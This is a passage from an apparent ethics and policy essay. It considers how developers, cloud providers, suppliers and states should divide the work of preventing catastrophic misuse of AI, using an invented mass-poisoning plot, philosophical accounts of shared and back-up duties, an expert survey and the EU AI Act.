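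The hosted developer in the invented case could make a smaller offer to the open-weight developer whose model the plotters downloaded. It could share its tests for dangerous questions now, and promise to help pay for stronger safeguards if the other company agreed to run the tests before publishing its next model. If the other company refused, the hosted developer would have a good excuse for the failure of that joint project, but it would still have to read its own flagged accounts.

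## How should the work of prevention be divided among developers, cloud providers and states?

Companies and states willing to prevent misuse still have to decide who should do what. The hosted developer could review more accounts, but perhaps the cloud provider should check its customers more carefully instead, or the police should re-examine old tips. Philosophers have proposed several principles for assigning a duty that more than one party could carry out. Under the best-known principles, the duty falls on those who contributed to the danger, those most able to remove it, those who profit from the activity behind it, or those the possible victims depend on.

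Most of this work concerns suffering that already exists, such as that caused by a famine. Before an attack there is no harm to remedy, so "contributing" has to mean making an attack more likely or more deadly.

### Contribution, capacity, benefit and dependence

It seems fair that whoever creates a danger should deal with it, as when a factory has to clean up the river it polluted. The rule also gives companies a reason to make safer products. In the invented case, the open-weight developer contributed more to the danger than the hosted developer, because its model answered questions that the hosted model refused.

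Contribution alone would make far too many parties responsible. The four plotters also needed electricity, a van and perhaps a chemistry textbook. To leave out the electricity company, we have to say which contributions matter, usually by asking who was careless or could have foreseen the harm. Responsibility then depends mostly on carelessness or foresight. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that the law does not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people organise by phone, and that developers of general-purpose models find it similarly hard to foresee how people will use them. They still think developers have responsibilities, because developers control what they release and a handful of them supply everyone else. Norhashim, in *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, reports a related debate in Singapore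 about whether a developer is more like a supplier of raw materials or a maker of components. The more a developer's design choices shape what the final product does, the more it resembles a component maker, and the greater its liability.

A worse problem for prevention is that the largest contributor may be unable to help. The open-weight developer, for example, cannot recall its model. Only the police, who contributed nothing to the plot, can arrest the plotters.

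One option is to give the duty to whoever is most able to carry it out, just as people on a beach might expect the strongest swimmer to rescue someone who is drowning. The philosopher David Miller objects that "most able" confuses how effectively someone can act with how hard it would be for them. The strongest swimmer may be terrified of the sea, while a weaker one would go in gladly. A company's capacity also doesn't depend on how the danger arose, so a careful company with a large safety team could have to deal with dangers created by a reckless one with none.

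Companies can also choose how much ability they have to prevent misuse. If duties depend on ability, a cloud provider can escape them by designing its service to see as little as possible of what its customers do, and a developer can escape them by publishing its model and losing control of it. It seems right to hold companies responsible for abilities they could reasonably have kept or acquired, but somebody then has to decide which abilities a company ought to have, and that requires a standard other than ability itself.

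Profit is a poor guide to who can prevent an attack, or even to who made it more likely, so duties shouldn't be divided by benefit alone. The principle is attractive because the cloud provider earns money from every hour that the plotters' machines run. But the provider may have earned a few thousand dollars from the four, and the open-weight developer nothing, since it gives its model away. The developer would then owe the least for the most dangerous contribution. Collins's example of Qantas, which would have owed nothing for a rival's crash even if it had gained passengers, also counts against relying on benefit alone. Benefit works better for deciding who should pay. A levy on companies that profit from AI could fund police specialists or a reporting centre, even if some of those companies were badly placed to catch anyone.

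In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argues that we have special duties to our children, patients or clients because they are vulnerable to our choices. He thinks this explains the duties better than a promise or an accepted role, which is how most people explain them. If one person's interests depend on another's choices, the other has a special responsibility to protect those interests, and the responsibility is stronger the more difference those choices can make. The same reasoning applies to strangers, so a person can have this responsibility without having agreed to it.

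Dependence differs from capacity when there are many possible helpers. If ten strong swimmers are on the beach, each can save a drowning man, but he doesn't depend on any one of them. If nine go home, he depends entirely on the tenth, even though the tenth swims no better than before. Similarly, the hosted developer's position changes so much when an employee reads the plotters' conversation because she may be the only person outside the plot who knows about it.

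The best objection to basing duties on dependence is that the more companies could stop an attack, the less the victims depend on each one. Five cloud providers could all say that the public does not depend on them. Goodin answers that when people depend on a group, its members must organise a scheme to protect them and then do their parts in it. That is a good answer, but it doesn't specify how large each part should be. Dependence may also result from somebody else's neglect. If a state cut its police budget until the public relied on software companies to catch poisoners, we might want the state to restore the budget before we gave the companies more to do.

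### Miller's connections and Young's four parameters

Since each principle fails in some cases, Miller combines them. In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), he assigns the duty to put right a bad situation by looking at the connections between the people who need help and those who might give it. A party may have caused the situation, be to blame for it, be able to remedy it, or belong to the same community as the victims. He later added having benefited from the situation. Any one of these connections can be enough if nobody else has a stronger one, because the purpose of assigning the duty is to get people helped. When several parties are connected, those with stronger connections should do more.

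Miller offers no formula for comparing different kinds of connection, and the result can depend heavily on how they are weighted. Suppose we score the open-weight developer 3 for contribution and 1 for capacity, and the cloud provider 1 for contribution and 2 for capacity. If both count equally, the developer has the stronger connection, by 4 to 3. If capacity counts three times as much, the cloud provider does, by 7 to 6. Each company will probably favour the weights that suit it, so it would help to agree on them before anyone knows which company will be involved in the next plot.

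Miller does remove some of the conflict by noting that the party that should act at once need not be the one that finally bears the cost. For example, a passing doctor should treat the victim of a road accident, and the careless driver should pay. Similarly, the cloud provider might have to shut down the plotters' machines immediately, while the developers pay for the system that warned it.

Iris Marion Young worked on a different kind of case. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she considers clothes that workers sew in dangerous factories for very low pay. Shoppers, shops, brands and factory owners may all follow accepted rules, and together they keep the system going. Young thinks everyone who takes part shares a responsibility to change it, which they can discharge only by acting with others. To help each of them work out what to do, she suggests four parameters:

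- *Power* is influence over the process. A large brand can change factory conditions more easily than a shopper can, and should concentrate on the parts it can influence most.
- *Privilege* is what a party gains from the present arrangement. Those who gain can usually afford to change their habits without serious hardship.
- *Interest* is what a party stands to gain from change. Young includes the factory workers themselves, who know the conditions best and could suffer from a badly designed reform.
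- *Collective ability* is how easily a party can use existing organisations. A union or a student association can act sooner than scattered individuals.

Power is close to capacity and privilege is close to benefit, but interest and collective ability are new. Interest is hard to apply to an attack because the future victims don't know who they are. Hospitals, insurers and city governments can partly stand in for them, since they would bear much of the cost and already have some experience of emergencies. Collective ability is more useful. The large cloud providers in the Frontier Model Forum could discuss suspicious customers there next month, while the supplier of materials would first have to find a trade association.

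Young meant her account for injustices without a clear culprit. The four plotters are plainly murderers, so her account fits the background to their plot better than the plot itself. That background includes the rush to release models and the lack of any place to compare warnings. Young also held that people who neglect this kind of responsibility deserve criticism but not blame. In a foreword to the book, Martha Nussbaum objects that people who had a responsibility and did nothing are to blame once the time for acting has passed. Nussbaum seems to be right, at least about companies. If a cloud provider ignored the problem for five years, the victims' families would have good reason to blame it.

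### Who should have done what about the four plotters

The table applies the four principles and Young's collective ability to the invented case. The ratings are judgements, and a reader could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Party | Contribution | Capacity | Benefit | Victims' dependence | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted developer | Small: its model answered some of the questions | High: it can read the conversations and close the account | Small: the price of an account | Very high once an employee knows of the plan | High if it belongs to an industry body |
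| Open-weight developer | Large: its model gave the help that the other refused | High before release, very low after it | Almost none from these users | High before release if no similar model exists | Moderate |
| Cloud provider | Moderate: the model ran on its machines | Moderate: it can stop the machines but doesn't know their purpose | Moderate: it earned rent for every hour | Moderate: other providers could replace it | High for the largest firms |
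| Supplier of materials | Large: the attack needs its goods | High: it can question the buyer, delay the order or call the police | Small: the profit on one order | High if the goods are hard to find elsewhere | Low |
| Each state | Little or none | Very high: it can search, arrest and compel others to help | None from the plot | Very high: nobody else may use force | High |

When someone at the hosted developer reads the conversation, the principles of capacity and dependence both assign responsibility to the developer, which should call the police even though its model contributed little. Once the police have the call, both principles assign responsibility to the state, although it contributed nothing. People who favour quite different principles could therefore agree on most of what should happen during the emergency.

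The principles conflict in the case of the open-weight developer. It should do a great deal if duties depend on contribution, but almost nothing if they depend on what it can do after the release. These judgements are compatible if its main duty comes before the release, when it can still test the model, remove dangerous knowledge or decide not to publish. A developer that is about to permanently lose its ability to prevent misuse should do more beforehand than one that can correct its mistakes later.

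The supplier bears a larger share of the duty than most discussions of AI would suggest. Although it has never thought about language models, it has met the customer and seen the order, and asking what the goods are for takes only a few minutes. Benefit matters least in this case because nobody earned much, and it would be odd to reduce the supplier's duty because of its thin profit margin.

The cloud provider's share is hard to settle because it rates neither very high nor very low on what it contributed, what it could do or what it gained. A small change in how much it can see of its customers, or in how easily the plotters could move to a competitor, would change its share.

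### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 people who work on AI risk, from 37 countries, where the duty of prevention should lie. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

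The researchers recruited participants by writing to a list of conference attendees and authors, asking participants to suggest colleagues, approaching professional networks, and letting people nominate themselves. They could track responses only from people invited directly or suggested by colleagues; 163 of these 826 people took part. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work, or three substantial publications or similar contributions. Among those who gave a region, 79% came from Europe or North America.

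For each of 24 risks, the experts estimated how severe the harm might be over five years, how vulnerable various groups and industries were, and how responsible each of seven kinds of actor was for addressing the risk. Except when naming their top concerns, they rated only risks they said they knew about. Eighty-four claimed expertise in the category closest to catastrophic misuse, which covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The responsibility scale ran from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible".

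General-purpose developers received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) did for most. People affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One participant argued that making affected people responsible would misplace the burden because they lack the power to reduce the risks.

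The results for cloud providers are less clear. Saeri and colleagues describe the responsibility of "infrastructure providers" as comparatively low in one passage but elsewhere list them among actors with moderate to high responsibility for many risks. The category also combines companies that rent out computers with companies that sell data, whose roles in stopping a poisoner have little in common.

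A survey like this can show what informed people expect, and expectations can matter morally. If everyone on a beach expects the lifeguard to rescue a drowning swimmer, they stay on the sand, and the swimmer depends on the lifeguard. Developers who know that regulators and other companies are counting on them have a stronger reason to act, or at least to say that they won't. The experts may also know facts that affect what each party's duty is, such as whether a filter in the model would stop more attacks than a check at the cloud provider.

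A high rating does not prove that a duty exists, because the questionnaire defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence. An expert who gave developers a 5 may have meant that they ought to act, that they have the skills to act, or that their products cause the harm. We therefore can't use the ratings to decide whether capacity or contribution is the better basis for a duty. The researchers say that much of the disagreement about responsibility is over values and that further data won't resolve it.

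The ratings also don't show how to divide the work. Experts scored each actor separately, so two actors with a 5 might each think the other should go first. Some experts may also have interpreted the question differently. One participant, writing about fraud, gave governance bodies a low rating because regulators make others deal with a risk, much as a judge deals with criminals without being responsible for their crimes, but another participant might have given regulators a 5 for the same work.

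Saeri and colleagues also warn that the two leading parties, developers and governments, could fail together. Competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, which gives them a reason to press governments for weaker rules. It would therefore be unwise to leave other parties without duties of their own.

### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider usually knows who pays the bill, at least if the customer gave a real name. It can record which chips the customer uses, how many and for how long, how much data moves in and out, and how much the machines communicate with one another. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues argued that providers could use such information, most of which they already have, to estimate how much computation a customer has used and whether the customer is training a large model or running a finished one.

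Cloud providers usually cannot tell what a customer is using a model for. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working closely together for weeks, which is hard to mistake for anything else. Running an open-weight model takes far fewer chips, and a hospital's use of it may look the same as a poisoner's. Even a customer running the largest open-weight model would not stand out at a big provider.

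When a cloud provider runs the model itself, however, the customer's questions and the model's answers pass through the provider's software, so the provider can filter them much as a developer that hosts its own model does. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell this kind of access as well as renting out machines. A provider's duty should therefore depend on which service it is selling, and one company may have quite different duties to two customers.

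Customer privacy prevents a cloud provider that only rents out machines from looking inside them for misuse. Its customers include hospitals, banks, law firms and its own competitors, and they would leave if its staff could read their files at will. European data protection law generally lets a provider handle personal data on a customer's behalf only as the customer instructs. Some providers also offer machines that encrypt data while it is in use, so that even the provider can't read it.

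A cloud provider can do quite a lot to prevent misuse while respecting customers' privacy. It can check a customer's identity, keep records of machine use, ask what a large order of chips is for, forbid certain uses in its contract, and answer a court order, all without anyone reading the customer's files.

Searching through usage records for plotters would still produce mostly false alarms, but a provider's records are much more useful when someone else tells it where to look. Suppose ten of a provider's million customers are planning an attack, and a very good filter flags 90% of the plotters and only 1% of everyone else. It would flag nine plotters and about 10,000 innocent customers, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged customers would be a plotter. Now suppose the hosted developer passes on a warning that narrows the search to 100 accounts, one of which belongs to a plotter. A customer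 whom the same filter flags in that group would have almost a 50% chance of being the plotter.

This suggests that a cloud provider should mainly be ready to respond. It should know who its larger customers are, keep records long enough to be useful, and have someone on duty who can receive a warning from a developer or the police and stop the machines. These duties are a burden, but a lighter one than monitoring every customer. They also avoid giving Amazon, Google or Microsoft an excuse to inspect the work of rival AI companies that rent their machines.

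The cloud industry's existing idea of shared responsibility won't settle the matter, because it does nothing to stop customers from harming other people. Under it, the provider protects the buildings and machines, and the customer protects the software and data it puts on them. This is a sensible way to protect the customer from burglars and hackers. Norhashim notes that participants in the Singapore discussion saw it as a possible model for AI.

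### Two plans for checking cloud customers

Heim, Fist and colleagues wanted governments to use cloud providers as intermediaries, roughly as they use banks to detect money laundering. Providers would protect models and hardware from theft, keep records that governments could use, verify their customers' identities and activities, and cut off customers who broke the rules. Only the largest users of computation would face the closest scrutiny, partly to protect everyone else's privacy.

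A rule that starts at the scale of a giant training run made sense in 2024 for a government that wanted to know who was training the most powerful models. It would miss the four plotters, because they only run a model that somebody else has trained, and open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. A lower threshold would cover the plotters, but it would also cover many universities and small businesses.

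The US government was working on a narrower plan at the same time. In January 2021, Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. In October 2023, Joe Biden added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department combined both requirements in a rule it proposed in January 2024. Providers would have had to collect a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same.

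The rule was still a proposal when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The department could still require identity checks under Trump's 2021 order, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule.

The proposal would have helped only a little in the invented case. It covered foreign customers, so the four could have asked a member who lived in the provider's country to open the account. The reports on AI training would also have missed them. A verified name would still have been valuable if the police had compared it with their old tip, and the provider could have obtained one without reading any files. Providers can verify names without waiting for a government to require it, at least for customers who rent dozens of advanced chips. Few honest businesses would move an entire project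 to a competitor that asks fewer questions to avoid giving their name.

### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The European Union's AI Act already divides duties among companies that provide general-purpose models, companies that provide AI systems (often built on such models), and "deployers", who use a system under their own authority (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). These terms can be confusing because many people in the industry call the first kind of company a "developer" and use "deployer" for a firm that adapts a model for others.

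| Position under the Act | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Either developer in the invented case, if its model is among the most capable | Test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents |
| Provider of a high-risk system | A company that turns the model into a tool for choosing job applicants | Manage risks throughout the system's life and make it accurate, robust and secure |
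| Deployer of a high-risk system | An employer that uses the tool | Follow the instructions, supervise the system, keep logs, stop using it if it seems dangerous |
| None of these | A company that only rents out machines, or the supplier of materials | None under the Act |

Importers and distributors have duties too. In effect, the Act assigns work according to each party's contribution and capacity. The company that builds a model deals with dangers present wherever people use it, while companies later in the supply chain deal with dangers that depend on the particular use. Gardhouse and colleagues think this is often efficient, because correcting a model that can produce something dangerous once is easier than having every company that builds on it add its own filter.

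Almost all the work of preventing deliberate misuse falls on providers of the most capable models. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act itself gives malicious misuse relatively little attention, while the accompanying Code of Practice is much more demanding. The Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. Providers that sign it must always assess four risks, including the risk that a model helps with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a risk is unacceptable, they must restrict the model or hold it back until they have added safeguards and assessed it again.

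The rules for high-risk systems would do little to stop people plotting a mass poisoning. A system counts as high-risk mainly because of its intended purpose, such as hiring, education or the administration of justice, or because it is part of a regulated product. Developers don't market systems for murder, so one that helps with a mass poisoning can fall outside the high-risk category, even though a system that sorts job applications is included. The high-risk duties have also been postponed until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

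Companies further down the supply chain often need information that only the original provider has. A 2026 amendment partly addresses this problem. A company that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, and the original provider must then supply technical documents, describe known weaknesses and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly stated that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses. This exemption gives providers an easy way to avoid helping, and it may hurt a careful new provider more than a careless one, which wouldn't have asked for the documents.

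Reed and colleagues doubt that contracts will fill such gaps, because companies treat much of this information as confidential and their customers may not know what to ask for. That is one reason they want the law to give suppliers duties of their own. (Microsoft, which is a supplier itself, funded their research, though it is not obvious that it would welcome the proposal.)

Companies that modify models can also be hard to place in one category. Wang and colleagues point to specialists who blur the line between making a system and using it by adapting models or building them into other products. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. A person who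 did this to the open-weight model and published the result could make it far more dangerous without becoming the provider of a general-purpose model.

The clearest gap concerns tools, the outside services that an AI agent may use to search a database, run a program or place an order. An agent is a system that can carry out a series of actions by itself. A company that only offers such a tool is not a provider, deployer, importer or distributor under the Act. If its tool forms part of a high-risk system, the company must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access to supply, unless it offers the tool to the public under a free and open-source licence. The Act has no such requirement for tools in other systems. So if the plotters connected their downloaded model to a chemical database and an ordering service, the Act would not require either service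 to notice the plot.

Wang and colleagues suggest that regulators decide which of these outsiders should have duties by tracing what they call the risk chain, the steps by which a harmful intention becomes an attack. For a biological weapon, these steps run from an idea to genetic data, then to a live organism that somebody must grow, test and release. For each step, regulators would ask what makes it difficult now, which rules rely on that difficulty, and whether AI removes it. Rules on dangerous materials, for instance, work less well if people can use a model to find substitutes that anyone may buy.

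In the invented case, this would probably mean assigning a duty to the ordering service before assigning one to the database. Thousands of people look up a chemical for every one who orders a large quantity of it, and the order comes with a delivery address. The service could hold unusual orders from new customers until a person checked them, whether a human or an AI agent had filled in the form.

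## Who must step in when the party with the first duty fails?

A fair division of the work doesn't help much if one of the parties ignores it. Suppose the open-weight developer in the invented case published its model without ever testing it. It had the first duty to test the model, meaning that it should have acted before anyone else. The hosted developer, the cloud provider and the two states must then ask whether its failure gives them a back-up duty. Fulfilling that duty would be what philosophers call taking up the slack, which means doing more than one's fair share because others do less than theirs.

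### Ten parties share a bill

Suppose it takes 100 units of resources to prevent a certain kind of attack. Ten parties owe 10 each, and four of them refuse to contribute. On one view, the other six still owe 10 each, so they supply 60 units. On the other, they should supply all 100 if they reasonably can, or about 16.7 each.

| What happens | Each of the six pays | Each of the four pays | Total supplied |
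|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays a fair share | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Four default and the six pay only their fair shares | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Four default and the six take up the slack | 16.7 | 0 | 100 |
| The six take up the slack and the four later repay them | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Sixty units may be well worth having if the money pays for inspectors, since a smaller team will still catch some plotters. But if it pays for a vaccine factory, 60 units may leave the factory unfinished and produce no vaccine. When anything below 100 units prevents nothing, six parties that each pay only their fair share of 10 waste all 60. They would do better to pay nothing, just as Dr Slice does better not to cut when nobody will stitch. But they could prevent the attack if each paid about 6.7 units more.

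These all-or-nothing cases also cause trouble for the second view. If no party could reasonably contribute more than 15 units, the six could raise only 90 and should contribute nothing. If one party contributes 16.7 while the other five contribute 10 each, its extra contribution is wasted too. So each should contribute the larger sum only if it has good reason to expect the others to do the same, and conditional commitments could provide that reason. Philosophers have mostly argued about easier cases. Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, and Fukuma (2022), in *Should We Take Up the Slack?*, both set aside cases in which a partial effort achieves nothing.

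### The case for stopping at a fair share

Asking the six to pay more seems to penalise them for being conscientious. L. Jonathan Cohen, Liam Murphy and David Miller have all argued that nobody owes more than a fair share. Murphy holds that a person who complies with a duty to help others shouldn't have to bear more than she would if everyone complied. He thinks the duty belongs in the first place to everyone who is able to help, and that each person owes a fair portion of it. (Collins would object that an unorganised group has no duty to divide into portions.)

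Miller's chapter *Taking up the slack?* (2013) is about cases where people can avert a harm together and know their fair shares, but some shirk. One of his examples is an agreement on fishing quotas that would protect the stock if every country kept to it. According to Fukuma, Miller thinks that justice requires each person to do their fair share, "neither more nor less", and that the shirkers alone are responsible for the injustice that remains. Cohen adds the practical worry that people will be more tempted to shirk if they know others have a duty to cover for them.

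Murphy, Miller and Cohen would not necessarily tell the last adult beside a pond where several children are drowning to save one and go home. Murphy thinks his principle may not apply to some special emergencies. Owen (2018) reports Miller's view that a state that has taken its fair share of refugees may still have a humanitarian duty, but not a duty of justice, to take in more if the burden is reasonable. Cohen regards the extra help as admirable but optional. The dispute is therefore largely about whether victims can demand the extra help and whether anyone may enforce it. On Miller's view, nobody could compel the six to pay the additional 6.7, though they might have a humanitarian duty to offer it.

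### The case for doing more

In his original article on famine, Peter Singer considered the objection that it would be unfair to expect him to give more than £5, since nobody would need to give more if everyone in his position gave £5. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley, 2023) quotes his answer that others are not giving, and that he will prevent more suffering by giving more than £5.

Stemplowska (2019), in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, argues against the idea that each person's share stays fixed. Suppose ten children are drowning in a pond beside ten adults, and one adult saves all ten children with no noticeable effort. If shares were fixed, the other nine would each still owe a rescue, although no children would be left to save. If we say their duties have lapsed, we admit that what a person owes depends on what others have already done. It is then hard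 to see why a duty can shrink when others do more but can't grow when they do less. Murphy could reply that a duty nobody can fulfil disappears, but that reply also makes the duty depend on what remains to be done.

She also points out that much of the need in the world results from wrongdoing. We may owe help to children orphaned by murder just as we owe it to children orphaned by disease. If another person's wrongdoing could never add to our duties, we would owe the first group nothing.

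This second argument is especially strong for catastrophic misuse. If everyone complied with morality, there would be no plotters and nothing to prevent, so everyone's fair share of prevention would be zero. A defender of fair shares could instead assume full compliance only from those with duties of prevention, and not from the plotters. But the careless open-weight developer is hard to classify. By publishing an untested model it made an attack more likely, as a wrongdoer might, and it also failed to do its part in prevention, like an adult who walks away from the pond. The cloud provider's extra work counts as its own fair share if we treat the developer as a wrongdoer, but as taking up slack if we treat the developer as an absent helper. It would be strange if the provider's duty depended on which description we chose.

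Stemplowska limits her argument to cases where people are in dire need. She doubts that lecturers must mark the exams that a lazy colleague has left unmarked. By the same reasoning, nobody else has to write a careless developer's annual safety report.

She also limits the duty to reasonable burdens, and Fukuma complains that she doesn't explain what is reasonable. He notes that each rescue may be harder than the last. The rescuer gets his suit wet saving the first boy, but may die saving the third. Fukuma would let people decide for themselves whether to take up the slack, but others could ask for their reasons and criticise them if the reasons were bad. *The limits of nonideal duties* (2024) defends Murphy on a related point, arguing that fair shares give an account of where our duties end, which defenders of slack-taking tend to omit. It also argues that Murphy's account may require as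 much help for victims as the rival view.

A limit is necessary. If nine of the ten parties defaulted, the tenth would face a bill for all 100 units, and few people would think it had to pay. But it would face the same bill, and have the same reason to refuse, if the other nine had gone bankrupt. The limit seems to depend on the size of the cost, whether or not the cost is unfair.

### What defaulters owe to those who cover for them

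Anja Karnein distinguishes what the parties owe to the people in danger from how the parties should treat one another. The six can rightly complain to the four, but their complaint doesn't justify letting somebody be poisoned. On her view, the six can have a duty to take up the slack even though this is unfair to them, and the four are still to blame.

Finley focuses on the complaint against those who fail to do their part. Suppose two swimmers could each easily save one of two drowning children, but one does nothing because he sees that the other could just manage to save both. He has wronged the child he should have saved, even though she survives. He has also wronged the other swimmer by leaving her his share of the work, which Finley calls burden dumping. Cohen, Murphy and Miller blame the unfairness on the principle that requires people to do more, whereas Finley blames the people whose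 failure made the extra work necessary.

Finley is inclined to agree with Karnein that unfairness doesn't weaken the duty to help, but does affect matters such as how much defaulters should pay in compensation. If each of the four defaulters later pays 10, the other six can recover about 6.7 each, and everyone will have paid 10 in the end. This would also address much of Cohen's worry about temptation, because defaulting would no longer save money, but all of this depends on someone being able to collect the debt.

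Someone who fails to do their share may deny having added to anyone else's burden. In another of Finley's examples, six children are drowning and three equally good swimmers are present. Each swimmer should save two and can save at most three. One saves three while Smith and Jones do nothing. Jones points out that Smith was never going to help, so the first swimmer would have had to save three children even if Jones had saved two, and Smith can say the same about Jones.

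Finley replies that Jones had good reason to care about the children and the overworked swimmer, and could have acted on it by doing her fair share of the rescues, whatever Smith did. Jones would have a better excuse if, like each of the two surgeons, she could do nothing useful alone. Even then, Finley would expect her to offer to do her part and urge Smith to do his, which is close to Goodin's test.

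Jones's defence rarely works for shared costs. If one of the four defaulters paid after all, the six parties already paying would each owe about 14.3 instead of 16.7.

Finley also gives a real example, Mare Nostrum, a search and rescue programme that Italy's navy began after more than 300 migrants died off the island of Lampedusa in 2013. Finley reports that people credit it with rescuing some 200,000 people in the year it ran. Italy found the programme expensive and asked other European Union states to help. The EU's border agency replaced it with an operation that critics said focused on border control instead of rescue. A party that keeps covering for others may eventually stop, so potential victims also have a reason to want the costs divided fairly.

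### Safeguards that nobody else can supply

In famine relief, one donor's money buys the same food as another's. AI safeguards are different, because the hosted developer can't test the open-weight developer's model before release or postpone the release. Doubling its own efforts may not achieve much either, since a misuser can avoid a strong safeguard by choosing a model with a weaker one. Six careful developers could each spend 16.7 units, 100 in all, on improving their own filters, and the four careless ones would still offer models without filters.

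Careful companies therefore have to meet the back-up duty in other ways. They can put pressure on careless companies, warn people, share their tools, or support defences at a later stage. The objection from fair shares affects each of these options quite differently.

It has little force against pressure, which aims to make the defaulting party do its own share. The six could criticise the four in public, ask customers to demand better safeguards, or campaign for a law. Miller, who insists that defaulters remain responsible, has no obvious reason to object. David Owen argues that states with a shared duty to protect refugees must also set up a way to enforce it, and that members of a group that fails to do so may owe more than their original shares. If the same is true of AI companies, a company that lobbied against safety rules has little ground to complain about having to make up for a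 competitor's neglect.

Passing on a warning usually takes very little effort, and often only one party can do it. If the hosted developer has read the plotters' questions, it can't leave the warning to the open-weight developer, which never saw them. So giving the warning is part of the hosted developer's own duty, even if the open-weight developer's carelessness made it necessary.

A company might try to limit this work by arranging not to hear about any more plots. Matthias Hoesch has defended something similar for refugees. He thinks a state must accept those who reach its border and have nowhere safe to go, even after it has taken its fair share, but may try to prevent more from arriving. Stemplowska compares this to a lake divided into ten zones, with one rescuer responsible for each. A rescuer who has saved one person fences off his zone, though he knows that the other nine will save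 nobody. A developer that dealt with its share of warnings and then closed the address where outsiders could send them would be doing much the same.

Shared tools raise a more serious problem of fairness. Suppose a careful developer spends 10 units creating a filter and would need to spend 1 more to adapt it for a careless rival. If it gives the filter away, the rival pays nothing and may decide to wait for next year's version too, as Cohen would predict. The companies could split the full cost and pay 5.5 each. But Karnein's distinction suggests that the price is a matter between the two companies, and that the careful one shouldn't withhold an urgently needed filter while they argue about it. (The rival must also be willing to use the filter, and people who download an open-weight model may be able to remove it.)

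Defence at a later stage comes closest to ordinary slack-taking. If developers release models carelessly, cloud providers have to check more customers, suppliers hold more orders, and states pay for more police officers and medical supplies. They all bear extra burdens because someone else did too little. The fair-shares objection applies fully here, but so do the replies to it. When the danger is mass death and the burden is reasonable, the provider should do the extra checks and then seek compensation from the developer.

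Some of the provider's extra work consists of avoiding contributing to an attack, rather than helping to prevent one. Stemplowska observes that you may normally hand a glass of water to a thirsty person, but not after you have seen somebody put poison in it. Similarly, a cloud provider that learns how readily a new model helps poisoners may have to stop renting machines to anonymous customers who want to run it. The provider can't excuse contributing to an attack by saying that the developer should have been more careful.

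A party that demands more from others may have neglected its own duties. For example, a state might cut its police budget and then order the cloud provider to carry out extra checks. Stemplowska argues that a state which refuses to take its share of refugees wrongs a more generous state by forcing it to take them instead. But if the first state won't act, it is permitted to use force on the refugees' behalf, and the second state has a duty to the refugees not to resist. Likewise, the provider would have to do the checks, but it would have one complaint about the extra work and another about being forced to do it by a state that had neglected its own duty.

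### The responsibility to protect

States have developed a back-up duty in some detail for mass atrocities. In 2001, seven years after the murder of about 800,000 people in Rwanda, the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty published its report *The Responsibility to Protect*. Members of the United Nations endorsed the idea unanimously at the 2005 World Summit, limiting it to genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. The UN now divides it into three "pillars":

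1. Each state must protect the people on its own territory from these crimes.
2. Other states should help it to do so.
3. If it fails, other states should take timely and decisive action to protect them.

The first pillar is the first duty, and the third is clearly a back-up duty. The second is valuable because some governments want to protect people but can't. Peacekeepers or better-trained police may help such a government, but a government that is organising the killing must be restrained. Even under the third pillar, the options include diplomacy and sanctions as well as force.

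The doctrine is much less clear about who should act if the UN Security Council doesn't. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution. The 2001 commission acknowledged that groups of states might need to intervene without the Council's approval if it failed in "conscience-shocking situations" (Erskine, 2014, *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect*). But the 2005 agreement allowed intervention only through the Council, so the third pillar has no agreed back-up of its own.

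Erskine examines one candidate, the coalition of the willing, a temporary group of states that volunteer for a particular task. One such coalition intervened in Kosovo in 1999 without the Council's authorisation, and another, led by Australia, intervened in East Timor that year with UN endorsement. Like Collins, she thinks a group without an established decision procedure can't have duties. Such a coalition doesn't exist before a crisis, so nobody can blame it for failing to act.

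The duties belong to the states that could form a coalition. Erskine draws on Held's argument that bystanders can be to blame for failing to organise. In Held's example, a man is bleeding to death under a collapsed building, and three strangers who could free him by lifting the beams together argue about how to do it until he dies. Erskine finds the argument more convincing for states than for the three strangers, who had very little time. People planning a genocide often stockpile weapons and spread hatred well beforehand, which gives other states time to organise.

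She concludes that when no single state or permanent body will act, each state that could contribute has a duty to help form a coalition and then take part in it. In Libya in 2011, a coalition acted under a Security Council resolution. She thinks that if the intervention had a just cause, states would have had a duty to act even without the resolution. She also denies that sharing the task reduces each state's responsibility. States can do more together than alone, so we should expect more of each of them, including those that stay out, because otherwise a state could avoid the duty by never joining.

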